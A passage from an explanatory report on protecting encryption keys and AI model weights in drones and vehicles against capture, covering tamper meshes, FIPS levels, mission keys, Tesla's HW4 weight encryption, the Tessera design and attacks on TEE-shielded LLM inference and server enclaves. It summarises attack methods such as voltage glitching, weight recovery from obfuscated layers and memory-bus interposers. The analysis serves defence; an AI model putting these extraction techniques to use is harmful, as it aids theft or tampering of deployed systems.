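Infineon has since patched its library, and YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable, according to *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025). Kondziela's employer, the security company NCC Group, had set out to reproduce the attack. Older YubiKeys remain vulnerable because their owners can't update them. A vehicle maker has the same problem if its affected chips don't accept updates. Even an updated chip needs a new private key if a captor may already have copied the old one.

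### How a module erases its keys

Banks have used tamper response for decades. According to the textbook chapter *Physical Tamper Resistance*, the first commercially successful security modules, the IBM 3848 and the VISA module, were small computers in strong metal boxes. They kept their keys in static memory whose power supply ran through switches on the lid, so opening the box cut the power and erased the keys.

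A captor can avoid a lid switch by drilling through the side. Later modules, such as IBM's 4758, therefore surround the electronics with a *sensing mesh*, a sheet of fine conductive tracks folded back and forth so that a drill is likely to cut one or short two together. The 4758 also had resin and an aluminium shield. A captor may try to bridge two points on a track with a wire and then cut between them, so a good mesh has several interleaved tracks in a layout that is hard to see, embedded in resin that damages the tracks when it is removed.

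A *detection circuit* monitors the mesh by comparing each track's resistance with its expected value. It can also read other sensors, such as light sensors that react when the case opens. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) explores protecting a whole system instead of a single module by sending radio waves through the inside of the case and detecting changes in the received signal.

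The tamper-detection circuit needs *backup power*, or a captor could disable it by switching the unit off or waiting for the main battery to die. A 220 milliamp-hour coin cell can supply 5 microamps for 44,000 hours, or about five years. When the cell runs down, the module has to erase its keys because it can no longer detect an attack.

Erasure has to finish before the captor can interrupt it. Overwriting 16 gigabytes of files at 500 megabytes a second takes 32 seconds, which is too long. The designer should instead encrypt all the files under one 32-byte key and keep that key only in the protected module. Overwriting the key takes microseconds and makes the files unreadable.

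Data can linger in memory for a while after the power is cut, an effect called *remanence*, so cutting the power is not a reliable way to erase it. Halderman and colleagues measured remanence in 2008 in dynamic memory (DRAM), the main memory of ordinary computers. At normal temperatures, the chips took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose everything. At −50°C, they lost less than 1% of their bits in ten minutes, and in liquid nitrogen one lost only 0.17% in an hour. Static memory also keeps its contents longer in the cold, and a cell that has held the same value for years may tend to start up with that value. Some modules prevent this by regularly swapping the stored 0s and 1s.

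A module should overwrite the key while it still has power, which takes very little energy. A 100-microfarad capacitor charged to 3 volts can supply 5 milliamps for more than 20 milliseconds before falling to 1.8 volts, which is ample time to overwrite a 32-byte key. Many modules also erase their keys when the temperature becomes unusually low, in case someone is freezing the memory before an attack.

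### The FIPS 140-3 levels

FIPS 140-3 is the American government's standard for cryptographic modules. It takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and has four levels, with very different requirements for hardware.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality components; no special defence against opening |
| 2 | An opaque case or coating, with seals or similar features that show tampering |
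| 3 | A strong case or hard coating; erasure when someone opens a cover or door; testing or sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage |
| 4 | A detection envelope around the whole module, with immediate erasure; sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against fault injection |

Tamper detection is mandatory only at the higher certification levels, although *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface* describes it as mandatory for certified modules. A level 2 module can meet the physical requirements with a good seal, which would not stop a captor. Even a level 3 module may have no detection circuit if it is a solid block of resin without a cover. A buyer who wants keys erased when someone drills into the side needs level 4 and should check the physical rating, because a certificate can list different levels for different sets of requirements.

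### Enclosures without a backup battery

Batteries add weight, wear out and complicate shipping and storage. In 2018 Immler and colleagues proposed an envelope that needs no battery because it acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF). *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) presented a version as a cover that any manufacturer of flexible circuit boards can produce. Some of the researchers worked at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation.

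The cover contains a fine mesh of electrodes. When the device starts, a circuit underneath checks the mesh for breaks and shorts, then measures the tiny capacitances between the electrodes. These vary from cover to cover, and the circuit turns them into a key that decrypts the device's firmware. The device doesn't store the key while the power is off, so it has nothing to erase if someone drills through the cover then. The damage changes the capacitances, so the circuit can't produce the right key at the next start. While the device is running, the circuit keeps monitoring the mesh, as a battery-backed module would.

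Immler and colleagues made 115 covers and subjected the design to physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, not level 4. The circuit needs error correction to produce the same key at different temperatures, but error correction can also repair the effect of a very small hole. Tolerating more temperature variation therefore makes it easier for an attacker to drill through the cover undetected.

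Götte and Scheuermann took a different approach in *Can't Touch This* (2022). They put a coarse mesh of ordinary circuit boards around the protected computer and spun it, so that a captor can't hold a drill or probe against any one spot. An accelerometer on the spinning part detects attempts to stop it. For example, a point 5 centimetres from the axis of a mesh turning 1,000 times a minute has an acceleration of

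(2π × 1,000/60)² × 0.05 ≈ 548 metres per second squared,

or about 56 times gravity. If the mesh slows to half speed, this falls to 14 times gravity, a change that a cheap sensor can easily detect. Götte and Scheuermann built a working prototype from off-the-shelf parts and found that a coarse mesh and an automotive accelerometer already gave useful security. A university workshop could therefore build a module of roughly commercial strength without the special processes needed for a very fine mesh.

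### Fitting these to a vehicle

Most of this technology comes from bank vaults and server rooms, where hardware stays still, warm and connected to power. A vehicle may vibrate for hours, crash, freeze and then spend six months in storage without power.

| Design | In storage | In a crash or heavy vibration | In the cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed mesh | The battery drains slowly; the keys go when it is empty | A cracked track or loose battery contact erases the keys | The battery weakens, and a low-temperature alarm may go off |
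| Cover that forms the key | Needs no power | A dent may change the key permanently | Measurements drift and need more error correction |
| Spinning mesh | The motor must run continuously | Sudden acceleration resembles an attack | Bearings stiffen |

The spinning design is a poor fit for a drone, which would have to carry the rotor and keep it turning. It might suit the operator's ground station, or the server that holds Uptane's online signing keys.

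False alarms would probably erase keys more often than real captures would. Suppose a fleet has 500 vehicles, each has a false alarm once in ten years, and captors take five vehicles a year. The fleet would then have 50 false erasures a year and five real ones, even though most engineers would call its alarms reliable.

The consequences of an alarm depend on what it erases. A hard landing could erase only the keys for the current mission, which the operator can reload in minutes. A break in the tamper mesh, which is rarer and more likely to indicate tampering, could erase the unit's identity key too. Erasing some keys after a crash makes sense because a crashed drone may well be captured. But an alarm while the vehicle is moving should not remove whatever it needs to land or pull over. The module can erase its stored keys and leave the software already in memory running until the vehicle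 has stopped.

Repair raises the same issue, because opening the box triggers the mesh whether the person is a technician or a captor. The makers of the early bank modules accepted that maintenance staff would erase the keys by opening the lid, and the bank's own staff reloaded them afterwards. A vehicle operator can do the same if reloading is routine, but somebody has to bring the vehicle in, because a unit that has erased its identity key can no longer prove over the air that it is genuine. A server that issued new keys without that proof would issue them to impostors.

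Heat limits how much the enclosure can cover. A computer that runs a large neural network can draw tens of watts, and resin and mesh make it harder to cool. On most vehicles, the practical choice is to enclose only a small module that holds the keys. The model's weights are then in main memory outside the enclosure whenever the vehicle is running, and Halderman's measurements apply to them.

A mesh, a battery and the labour to fit them may add too much to the price of a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. A secure element with a unique key is affordable, and if the maker also keeps every shared secret off the drone, it loses little when someone breaks the secure element. A good enclosure would add only a small fraction to the price of a vehicle like the $2.5 million Dive-LD.

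### Keys loaded for one mission

An operator can avoid much of this by leaving keys off the vehicle until the vehicle needs them. Before launch, a technician loads the keys for that mission into memory that loses its contents without power. A drone stolen from a warehouse then has no mission keys, and one captured during a mission has keys that the operator can let expire within days.

Militaries have long used this approach for radios, loading the keys from portable devices. The loading device, or the ground station behind it, becomes a much better target than any single drone, so it should have the strong enclosure that the drones can't carry.

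Such keys stay in memory until the power fails or something erases them. The Dive-LD that Iran captured had drifted for more than a day. If its electronics still had power when the Iranians reached it, any keys in its memory would still have been there unless something had erased them. A timer helps in such cases by erasing the keys if the mission overruns by a set number of hours. Unlike a remote command to erase, a timer works out of radio contact. The operator has to allow enough hours that a vehicle delayed by currents doesn't lose its keys on the way home.

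A brief loss of power that restarts a drone's computer in the air would erase the keys the drone needs to rejoin the network. A small backup power supply for the key memory can preserve the keys through a restart, but it also preserves them for a captor who reaches the drone quickly.

The designer can also split a key between the two kinds of storage. The secure element permanently holds a random number *A*, the technician loads a random-looking number *B* for each mission, and the vehicle combines them to get the key. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key. A captor who breaks the secure element of a powered-down vehicle gets only *A*, and a thief who steals the loading device gets only *B*. This works well for the key that decrypts stored weights, because someone who steals a parked vehicle can't decrypt them.

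Driverless taxis and delivery robots have nobody to load keys before each trip. They can fetch *B* from the operator's server when they start, and the operator can stop sending it to a vehicle that has gone missing.

### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), which replaced two memos from 1999 and 2001. The department last amended it in December 2020, and GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2020), lists that version as current. *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, had called for department-wide direction on carrying out the earlier policy.

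The directive protects "critical program information", broadly the parts of a system whose loss would cost the United States a technical advantage. It calls for "cost-effective, risk-based protections, to include AT [anti-tamper measures] when warranted", so not every system must have them. Each military service must decide what is warranted based on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. The directive aims to "prevent or delay" exploitation, which is a realistic goal for these measures.

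If a programme needs protection, its anti-tamper plan must cover how the protection works, how it will be evaluated and, where applicable, how the programme will manage its keys. Each service must arrange evaluations independent of the programme, and the NSA confirms that the cryptography is as strong as the anti-tamper protection requires. The directive also covers exports and urgent wartime purchases. It does not mention meshes, secure elements or FIPS levels. The Air Force is responsible for technical guidance, much of which is not public.

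For armed systems, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, also requires hardware and software to have "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms. These must be in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The requirement concerns altering a captured weapon's software as much as copying it. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so a survey vehicle like the Dive-LD would fall only under the 2015 directive, and only if it carried critical program information.

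The 2023 wording on anti-tamper in Directive 3000.09 is probably still in force, but the directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that the short deadline and the memorandum's aim of removing barriers to rapid deployment raised the risk that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for a limited revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. *DoW Issuances*, the official list from the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), showed the January 2023 text in a version with entries up to June. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have become public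 since.

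## Encrypting the model's weights in storage and in use

A well-protected key keeps the weights safe while a vehicle is switched off, but the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model. *Homomorphic encryption* would avoid this by allowing calculation on encrypted data. However, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that it is often too slow for language models that have to answer quickly. A vehicle's vision model usually has even less time. So every running unit decrypts its weights somewhere, and a captor who can read them there can copy them.

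Units also normally share the same weights, so a captor who extracts them from one unit has them for all. This differs from a login key unique to each unit, which gives a captor no access to the others. Encrypting each unit's weights under a different key does not solve the problem, because every copy decrypts to the same numbers.

Suppose a captor has a 5% chance of extracting the weights from each captured unit. The chance of at least one success in *n* captures is

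1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 51% after 14 captures and 92% after fifty. To keep it below 10% over fifty captures, the maker would have to reduce the 5% to about 0.2%.

This assumes that each capture has an independent chance of success, as it does when extraction fails because of crash damage, timely erasure or a chip that stopped working in the laboratory. If the 5% is instead the chance that the captor's laboratory can defeat the design at all, it remains 5% after fifty captures. But laboratories learn from their failures, so the true figure is probably much closer to 92% than to 5%.

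Unique keys still help protect weights the captor doesn't have yet. As with broadcast encryption, the maker can exclude lost units from each new version, so a captor who broke one of them last year can't read this year's model. The maker can also put fewer models on board, for example by leaving the weights that recognise submarines off a vehicle that inspects harbour walls.

Researchers have published more ways to protect the models in phones, vehicles and other devices from theft than from inputs designed to fool them. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defences aimed to protect the maker's intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers concerned inputs that fool a model, but no defence paper addressed them. A drone operator may worry more about the model being fooled than copied, but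 encryption helps a little with both, because attackers can find a model's mistakes more easily when they have its weights.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, is the best public account of weight encryption in a real vehicle. The researchers analysed Hardware 4 (HW4), the driver-assistance computer that Tesla introduced in 2023, and broke its weight encryption. They presented the work at RuhrSec, a security conference in Bochum, probably on 20 or 21 February 2025. The slides are undated, but HGI's *RuhrSec 2025 offers knowledge transfer and networking* gives those dates for that year's conference.

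Tesla's earlier computers were easier targets. Those from 2016 and 2017 used Nvidia's Tegra X2 and stored their files unencrypted. A later CCC talk, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, described breaking that chip's secure boot too. HW3 and HW4 have encrypted storage and Tesla-designed chips. Each HW4 chip contains a neural processor, a main processor that runs Linux, and several small processors, including one for security and one for safety.

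The weights reach the neural processor like this:

1. The computer logs in to Tesla's servers with a private *board key* and downloads the weights, which Tesla has encrypted under a *weight key*.
2. The server encrypts the weight key with the public key of that particular computer, signs the message and sends it.
3. The safety processor checks Tesla's signature against a public key in its firmware, then decrypts the weight key with help from the security processor.
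4. The chip encrypts the weight key again, this time under an AES key in its own hardware, adds a tag that would reveal any change, and saves the result in flash memory.
5. To run the model, the chip loads the encrypted weights into memory reserved for the neural processor, recovers the weight key from flash and decrypts the weights there. They never leave that memory in readable form.

With this design, someone who copies the storage or takes over Linux on the main processor gets only encrypted weights.

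The researchers attacked the start of secure boot. They replaced Tesla's root certificate with their own and used a brief voltage drop to make the security processor accept it, although it didn't match the fingerprint stored in the chip. Every later signature check then passed, because each signature traced back to the researchers' certificate.

The fault worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts. At 33 attempts a second, that is about one success every six seconds, and the whole measurement took half an hour. A Raspberry Pi Pico, a circuit board that costs a few dollars, controlled the timing. The team measured only one chip, so others may be easier or harder to fault.

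An earlier CCC talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (December 2023), had described a voltage attack on Autopilot that gave the speakers root access, the operating system's highest level of privilege. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that HW4 added no protection over HW3, although they had to remove more components from the board. HW4 was already in cars when the earlier talk took place, so Tesla was not ignoring a warning.

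With control of the start-up, the researchers could reach some of the keys but not others.

| Key | What it does | Could the researchers extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Proves the computer's identity to Tesla's servers | Yes |
| Weight key | Decrypts the weights | Yes |
| Storage key | Encrypts the computer's files | Perhaps; they put a question mark beside it |
| The chip's root key and its AES and authentication keys | Protect or generate other keys | Apparently not |

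When software needs one of the safe keys, the hardware copies it from permanent memory straight into a *key slot* in the cipher circuit. The software can use the circuit to encrypt or decrypt data with that key, but it can't read the key. The weight key, by contrast, passes through the safety processor's ordinary memory in step 3, where any software on that processor can read it. The board key similarly appears in the security processor's memory.

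Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using key slots wherever possible. Key slots protect a login key well, because a captor who can't copy the key has to keep that chip running and loses access when the operator cancels the account. They protect weights less well, because the captor needs the slot to work only once to get a copy of the model that will run on any computer. To prevent this, the hardware must also stop software, even software with full control of the chip, from sending the decrypted weights anywhere except the neural processor.

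The slides list the weight key as extractable but do not show any decrypted weights. The researchers see this kind of access as a threat to Tesla's property, but also as useful because it lets outsiders look for privacy violations, recover camera recordings after a crash and test the model for dangerous mistakes. They expect later hardware to block this access.

### Whether cars share a weight key

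Tesla encrypts the message in step 2 separately for each car, but it is unclear from the slides whether the weight key inside it is unique to that car or the same for every car on that release.

A shared key would be much more convenient. If the weights took up a gigabyte and a million cars needed them, Tesla would have to prepare a million different files, a petabyte in all, to use a unique key for each car. With one key per release, it could prepare a single file, let ordinary download servers distribute it, and send each car a short message with the key. The existence of that message is weak evidence for a shared key, since a car with its own permanent weight key wouldn't need the server to send one.

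If all cars share one key, anyone who learns it can decrypt the weights in any car's download without physical access to that car. A 32-byte key is far easier to pass around than a gigabyte of weights. If each car has its own key, the captor can decrypt only the captured car's download. But that download presumably contains the same model as every other car's, so for the current release the captor gains nearly as much as with a shared key.

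The difference is greater for later releases. If every release has a new weight key, the captor must also get the next key, either from the server or by breaking another car's security. This protects the next model only if the server refuses to send the key. A computer on a bench that logs in with a genuine board key looks much like a parked car, so Tesla would need another sign that the computer was missing, such as a theft report or months without driving.

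### Decrypting weights on the way to the accelerator

Most drone and robot makers buy their computers instead of designing their own chips, and those computers may have no protected memory for the weights. On Nvidia's Jetson boards, the CPU and the accelerator that runs the neural network share the same memory chips. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) loaded three small public models on a Jetson AGX Xavier, the generation before the Orin that Ukrainian investigators found in Zaporizhzhia. A second program then read every byte of the weights correctly from the shared memory. The program needed root access but did not have to exploit a software bug.

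Encrypting the storage wouldn't have prevented this, because the computer had already decrypted the weights to run them. A maker who uses such a board therefore depends on secure boot and on never letting anyone get root access. Unitree's Bluetooth bugs gave attackers root access.

Naskar's proposed solution, Tessera, keeps the weights encrypted even in main memory. A small cipher circuit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts the weights as they pass, one 64-byte *line* (the smallest amount the memory normally delivers) at a time. Readable weights exist only in the accelerator's on-chip memory, which the ordinary processor can't reach, and only for the part of the model in use. If the operating system interrupts the model to run something else, the hardware wipes the on-chip memory first.

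In this design, each device has an RSA key pair whose private key is stored in the chip's fuses, where only a secure enclave can access it. The developer encrypts each model's weights once with that model's own AES key, then encrypts the AES key separately for each device, together with a fingerprint that identifies the program allowed to use it. When that program loads the model, the enclave decrypts the AES key, checks the program's identity and writes the key directly into the cipher circuit, so the key never enters main memory.

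The model key is therefore shared across the fleet, as Tesla's might be. Tessera makes the key harder to extract, but anyone who extracted it once could still decrypt the weight files of every device.

To avoid slowing the accelerator, Tessera uses AES in *counter mode*. The circuit encrypts a counter with AES to produce a string of random-looking bits called a *keystream*, then flips each stored bit where the keystream has a 1. Since the counter depends only on the address of the line, the circuit can compute the keystream while the memory is still fetching the data. Naskar measured how long the computation and the fetch each take, in billionths of a second.

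| Computer | Computing the keystream for one line | Fetching one line from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intel i9-12900H laptop processor | 4.2 | 71.6 |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 16.8 | 43.2 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 12.1 | 38.7 |

In each case the keystream is ready before the data arrives. A circuit that started decrypting only after the data arrived would limit the Xavier's memory to 72% of its full speed, since 43.2 / (43.2 + 16.8) = 0.72.

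Naskar measured only these delays and the copying of the weights. Nobody has built the chip, and the headline overhead of 1.6% is a projection based on the assumption that the final bit-flipping step adds two clock cycles to each burst of 128 (2/128 is about 1.6%). The estimates of chip area (0.04 square millimetres) and power (90 milliwatts) come from published figures for similar circuits.

The measured delays also understate the problem, because an accelerator requests many lines at once instead of waiting for each to arrive. At the 22.4 gigabytes a second that Naskar assumes, a new line arrives every 2.9 billionths of a second, faster than any of the three computers produced a keystream in software. Naskar's design addresses this with dedicated hardware that starts new calculations before earlier ones finish. But Nvidia rates the AGX Orin's memory at about 205 gigabytes a second, so the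 Orin would need roughly nine times as much of that hardware. That would still be a tiny part of the chip, and the design would probably still work, but nobody has tested it at the speed a real vehicle computer needs.

Naskar also overstates Tessera's advantage by comparing it with encryption that works on whole 4,096-byte pages. As Naskar calculates, such encryption would multiply memory traffic by up to 32, because the computer would have to fetch a full page to read a 128-byte piece of the model. But the memory encryption that AMD and Intel sell lets software choose which pages to encrypt, then encrypts and decrypts them in small blocks. Tessera's real advantage over it is that software on the ordinary processor never gets readable weights.

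### Gaps in Tessera's design

Counter mode is safe only if the circuit never uses the same stretch of keystream for two different pieces of data. Suppose a stored weight is 1001 in binary and the keystream at that address is 1100, so the encrypted weight is 0101. An update changes the weight to 1011, but the developer keeps the same key and the same *nonce*, a number that is supposed to make each model's counters different. The keystream is still 1100, so the new encrypted weight is 0111.

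A captor who has both files can compare 0101 with 0111 and see that only the third bit changed. Anyone who knows the old weight can flip its third bit to get the new weight without a key. Comparing the whole files shows which layers the developer retrained and, if the old version has leaked, reveals the entire new version.

Naskar specifies a nonce for each model but doesn't require a new one for each version of it. To fix this, the developer only has to generate a new key or nonce for every release. This step must be automated, because the updated model will run correctly even if the developer forgets, so nothing will reveal the mistake.

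The same mistake could happen within one line. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte line needs four blocks of keystream, each from a different counter. Naskar's formula gives only one counter per line. If the circuit used the keystream block from that counter four times, a captor could compare the four quarters of every line in a single file, without needing an update. Many models contain long runs of zeros, and where a run filled one quarter of a line, the encrypted quarter would be the keystream itself, which would decrypt the other three.

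To solve this, the line number has to be multiplied by four before 0, 1, 2 and 3 are added, so that line 10 uses counters 40 to 43 and line 11 uses 44 to 47. Without the multiplication, line 10 would use counters 10 to 13 and line 11 would use 11 to 14, so most of the keystream would be reused. Multiplying by four reduces the largest possible model from 256 gibibytes to 64, which is still more than any drone carries. Naskar's estimate of the circuit's size does allow for four blocks per line, so the error looks like an omission in the formula rather than a misunderstanding. But a chip built from the formula as written would leak, and no update could repair it.

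A third problem with basing the counter on physical addresses is that the developer encrypts the weights before shipping them and can't know where in memory each device will load them. The weights will decrypt correctly only at the addresses the developer assumed. Counting from the start of the model file would avoid this.

Naskar acknowledges the most serious gap, which is that nothing detects altered weights. In the example above, a captor who changes the encrypted 0101 to 1101 changes the decrypted weight from 1001 to 0001, and can choose which bit to flip without the key. Checking the weights against the signed manifest at start-up doesn't detect changes made in memory afterwards. An implant in a recovered vehicle could make such changes, causing the vehicle to misread certain objects while its stored files remained unchanged.

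Naskar suggests attaching an authentication tag to each line and organising the tags in a tree, with its root in the enclave. An eight-byte tag for every 64 bytes would increase memory traffic by 12.5%, far more than the projected 1.6%. The tree may be unnecessary, because it is meant to stop someone from restoring old data at the same address, and weights don't change while the model is running. If each tag also covered the line's position and the model's version, a line from an older version would fail the check.

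Tessera's threat model allows the captor to control the operating system, freeze the memory chips or probe the wires to them. But it excludes voltage faults, power measurements and opening the chip, which a captor with lab equipment would try next. Power measurements revealed the key of the Philips lamps, and Kühnapfel and colleagues used a voltage fault on Tesla's computer. If a fault let unsigned software run in Tessera's enclave, that software might read the model key, just as the researchers' software could on Tesla's safety processor. A captor may also copy the model's behaviour without any key, by studying its answers.

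### Running part of the model in a trusted execution environment

A maker who can't add a cipher circuit can try using the trusted execution environment (TEE) that many existing chips have, a protected area whose contents even the operating system isn't supposed to be able to read. The simplest approach is to run the whole model there. *TensorShield* (2025) describes one such system, Occlumency, which loads the weights a piece at a time because the protected area is small. Enlarging this area leaves less memory for other programs. If a computer has 8 gigabytes and the TEE reserves 2 for the largest model it may ever run, other programs have to share 6. The TEEs in ordinary devices also usually can't use the accelerator securely, and without it a large model may be too slow to steer a vehicle.

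Researchers have therefore tried to shield only part of the model. Some schemes put one early layer in the TEE, while others put a late layer or the largest weights there. *Amulet* (2025) points out that the exposed part still contains much of what the model has learned.

A more ambitious approach exposes all the heavy layers to the accelerator but disguises their weights. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and a tiny layer has two columns of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 5). The correct outputs are 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Before handing the layer to the accelerator, the TEE doubles the second column to (6, 10) and puts it first. The accelerator returns 22 and 4. The TEE then halves the 22 and swaps the two numbers to recover 4 and 11. For a layer with 4,096 columns of 4,096 weights, the accelerator does nearly 17 million multiplications per input, while the TEE does only 4,096 divisions.

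The disguise has to be this simple so that the TEE can undo it with little computation. Adding a completely random number to every weight would hide them all, but to correct the result, the TEE would have to multiply the input by all those random numbers, which is as much work as running the layer itself.

Shuffling and scaling the columns of a model's weights disguises them, but scaling leaves each column's direction unchanged. For example, doubling (3, 5) gives (6, 10), which is longer but points in the same direction. Companies often start from a public model and adjust it with their own data, which changes most weights only slightly. A captor can then undo the shuffling by matching each disguised column to the public model's column that points in nearly the same direction.

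Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that several leading schemes share this weakness. They expressed the schemes as combinations of four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, altering a few scattered weights and adding a structured mask. They then built one attack that works against any combination. It broke ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all of which appeared at major conferences in 2025. The attack produced a model about as good as the original, using at most 1% of the data the developer had needed for its adjustments.

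The TEE in these schemes usually changes the mask on the weights every few rounds. Zhou and colleagues found that this helps an attacker, although replacing a key normally limits what a thief can learn. A structured mask distorts the weights in only a small number of directions and leaves them exact in all the others. Each new mask distorts the same weights in different directions, so an attacker who records several versions can work out the masks and remove them.

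Zhou and colleagues also proposed two stronger operations, which mix columns together and disturb the rows. Against these, their attack did no better on average than an attacker who could see only the model's answers. They tested the new defence only against their existing attack, not one redesigned to defeat it, and do not claim that it is secure in general.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents a separate attack on ArrowCloak that reconstructs the weights from the public starting model, its published architecture and the disguised weights. The attacker doesn't need to query the model or collect any data.

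Training a model from scratch prevents attacks that rely on a public version, but not the attack that Saini and colleagues describe. That attack targets schemes that add random noise to hide the data passing between the TEE and the accelerator. The TEE must then subtract the noise's effect, which would take too long to calculate afresh each time. So these systems prepare a small set of noise patterns in advance, store the effect of each one, and mix the patterns in random proportions.

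The mixtures look random, but they have a structure that an attacker can learn. If each pattern consists of three numbers, it is an arrow in ordinary space, and every mixture of two patterns lies in the same plane. An attacker who observes enough mixtures can work out that plane. The noise has no effect at right angles to the plane, so the attacker sees the data in that direction without any noise. The same weakness exists in real patterns, which have thousands of numbers, because a few stored patterns still cover only a few directions.

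Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one of the 32 layers of the language model LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, the whole model would take a little over three hours. They also defeated the integrity checks in two systems, Soter and TSQP, in which the TEE hides test inputs with known answers among the real inputs. Soter makes its test inputs by mixing ten stored ones, so an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. In a vehicle, an attacker could falsify the vision model's results without triggering an alarm.

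Both groups assumed a perfect TEE. Their attacks exploit only what the scheme deliberately sends to the accelerator, so a better TEE wouldn't help. Partial shielding may stop a casual copier, but it is a poor substitute for an accelerator with protected memory in a vehicle that a capable adversary is likely to capture.

### Attacks on the memory of server enclaves

Server processors have much larger TEEs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect an entire virtual computer and encrypt all its memory, and a large vehicle could carry such a processor. Nvidia extends the protection to its server accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected at all times, including in the accelerator's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) specifies that the weights in that memory are not encrypted. The hardware only controls which programs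 may read them, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow.

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access could cheaply defeat the processors' memory encryption using an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer costing less than €50 to redirect the processor to memory it should not have been able to reach. The attack worked on both Intel and AMD servers.

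*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the newer DDR5 memory that reads the memory traffic without altering it. The setup used second-hand equipment and cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

Both attacks exploit how the chip makers chose to encrypt memory. The processor encrypts data with a key and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always looks the same on the wires (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An eavesdropper can't read a value directly but can tell when it appears at that address again.

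That was enough to extract a signing key. While making a signature, the processor fills a small table with values, then uses a few bits of a secret number at a time to choose which ones to look up. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted table entries and recognised each one when the processor used it, which revealed the secret number. As in the EUCLEAK attack, knowing that number for a single signature is enough to calculate the signing key.

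The key they obtained was the one Intel processors use for *attestation*, a signed report by which a computer proves what software it is running. With it, they could sign reports for software that had no protection and pass off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. An operator's server might send a weight key only to units that attest to running genuine software. A captor with a stolen attestation key could get the server to send the weight key to an ordinary laptop.

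Every Intel processor has its own attestation key, so in principle a stolen key compromises only one machine. But Keysight (2025) notes that a server can't detect whether a report comes from a stolen key. A service that accepts any genuine processor is therefore open to anyone who has broken one. A fleet operator knows which units it owns, so it can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from those units and refusing any it has listed as lost.

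Secret Network, a blockchain worth about $57 million, kept the same master key in the enclave of every computer that ran it. The network knew its members, but Chuang and colleagues still got the master key for the whole network by attacking one of these computers. A fleet of vehicles that shared one key for the model's weights would have the same weakness.

Intel's older TEE for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. It could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up the stronger method to reach a terabyte on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update can change the encryption method in existing processors. Intel says that an optional integrity mode on its newer server chips gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it considers physical interposers outside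 the scope of its memory encryption. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction, leaves protection against physical attacks to whoever runs the building. That is reasonable for a data centre with guards and locked cages. Some services that relied on these TEEs have responded to TEE.fail by checking that each processor is in a secure location, but a drone would fail that check on every flight.

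These attacks threaten weights less directly than signing keys. Weights don't change while the model is running, and each has its own address, so an eavesdropper repeatedly sees the same encrypted bytes and learns little from them. The danger is that the processor handles the weight key in the same encrypted memory. Tessera avoids this by sending the key straight to the cipher circuit, so an interposer that only listens would get nothing useful, provided the developer corrects the counters. An interposer that alters data could still corrupt the weights until the design includes authentication tags.

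Fitting an interposer is also easier in a server, where memory modules plug into slots. Vehicle computers, including Tesla's, generally have memory chips soldered to the board. A captor would have to remove the chips and mount them on an adapter, which is delicate work but routine for a laboratory that repairs or copies electronics. Memory inside the same package as the processor is harder to reach, which makes it the better choice between two otherwise similar vehicle computers.

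## Recovering a model from its power use and its answers

Even if a vehicle's weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerator and the captor never gets a key, the accelerator must still compute with the decrypted weights, and the vehicle must act on the result. The captor can therefore measure the hardware while it computes, or feed the vehicle inputs and learn from its outputs.

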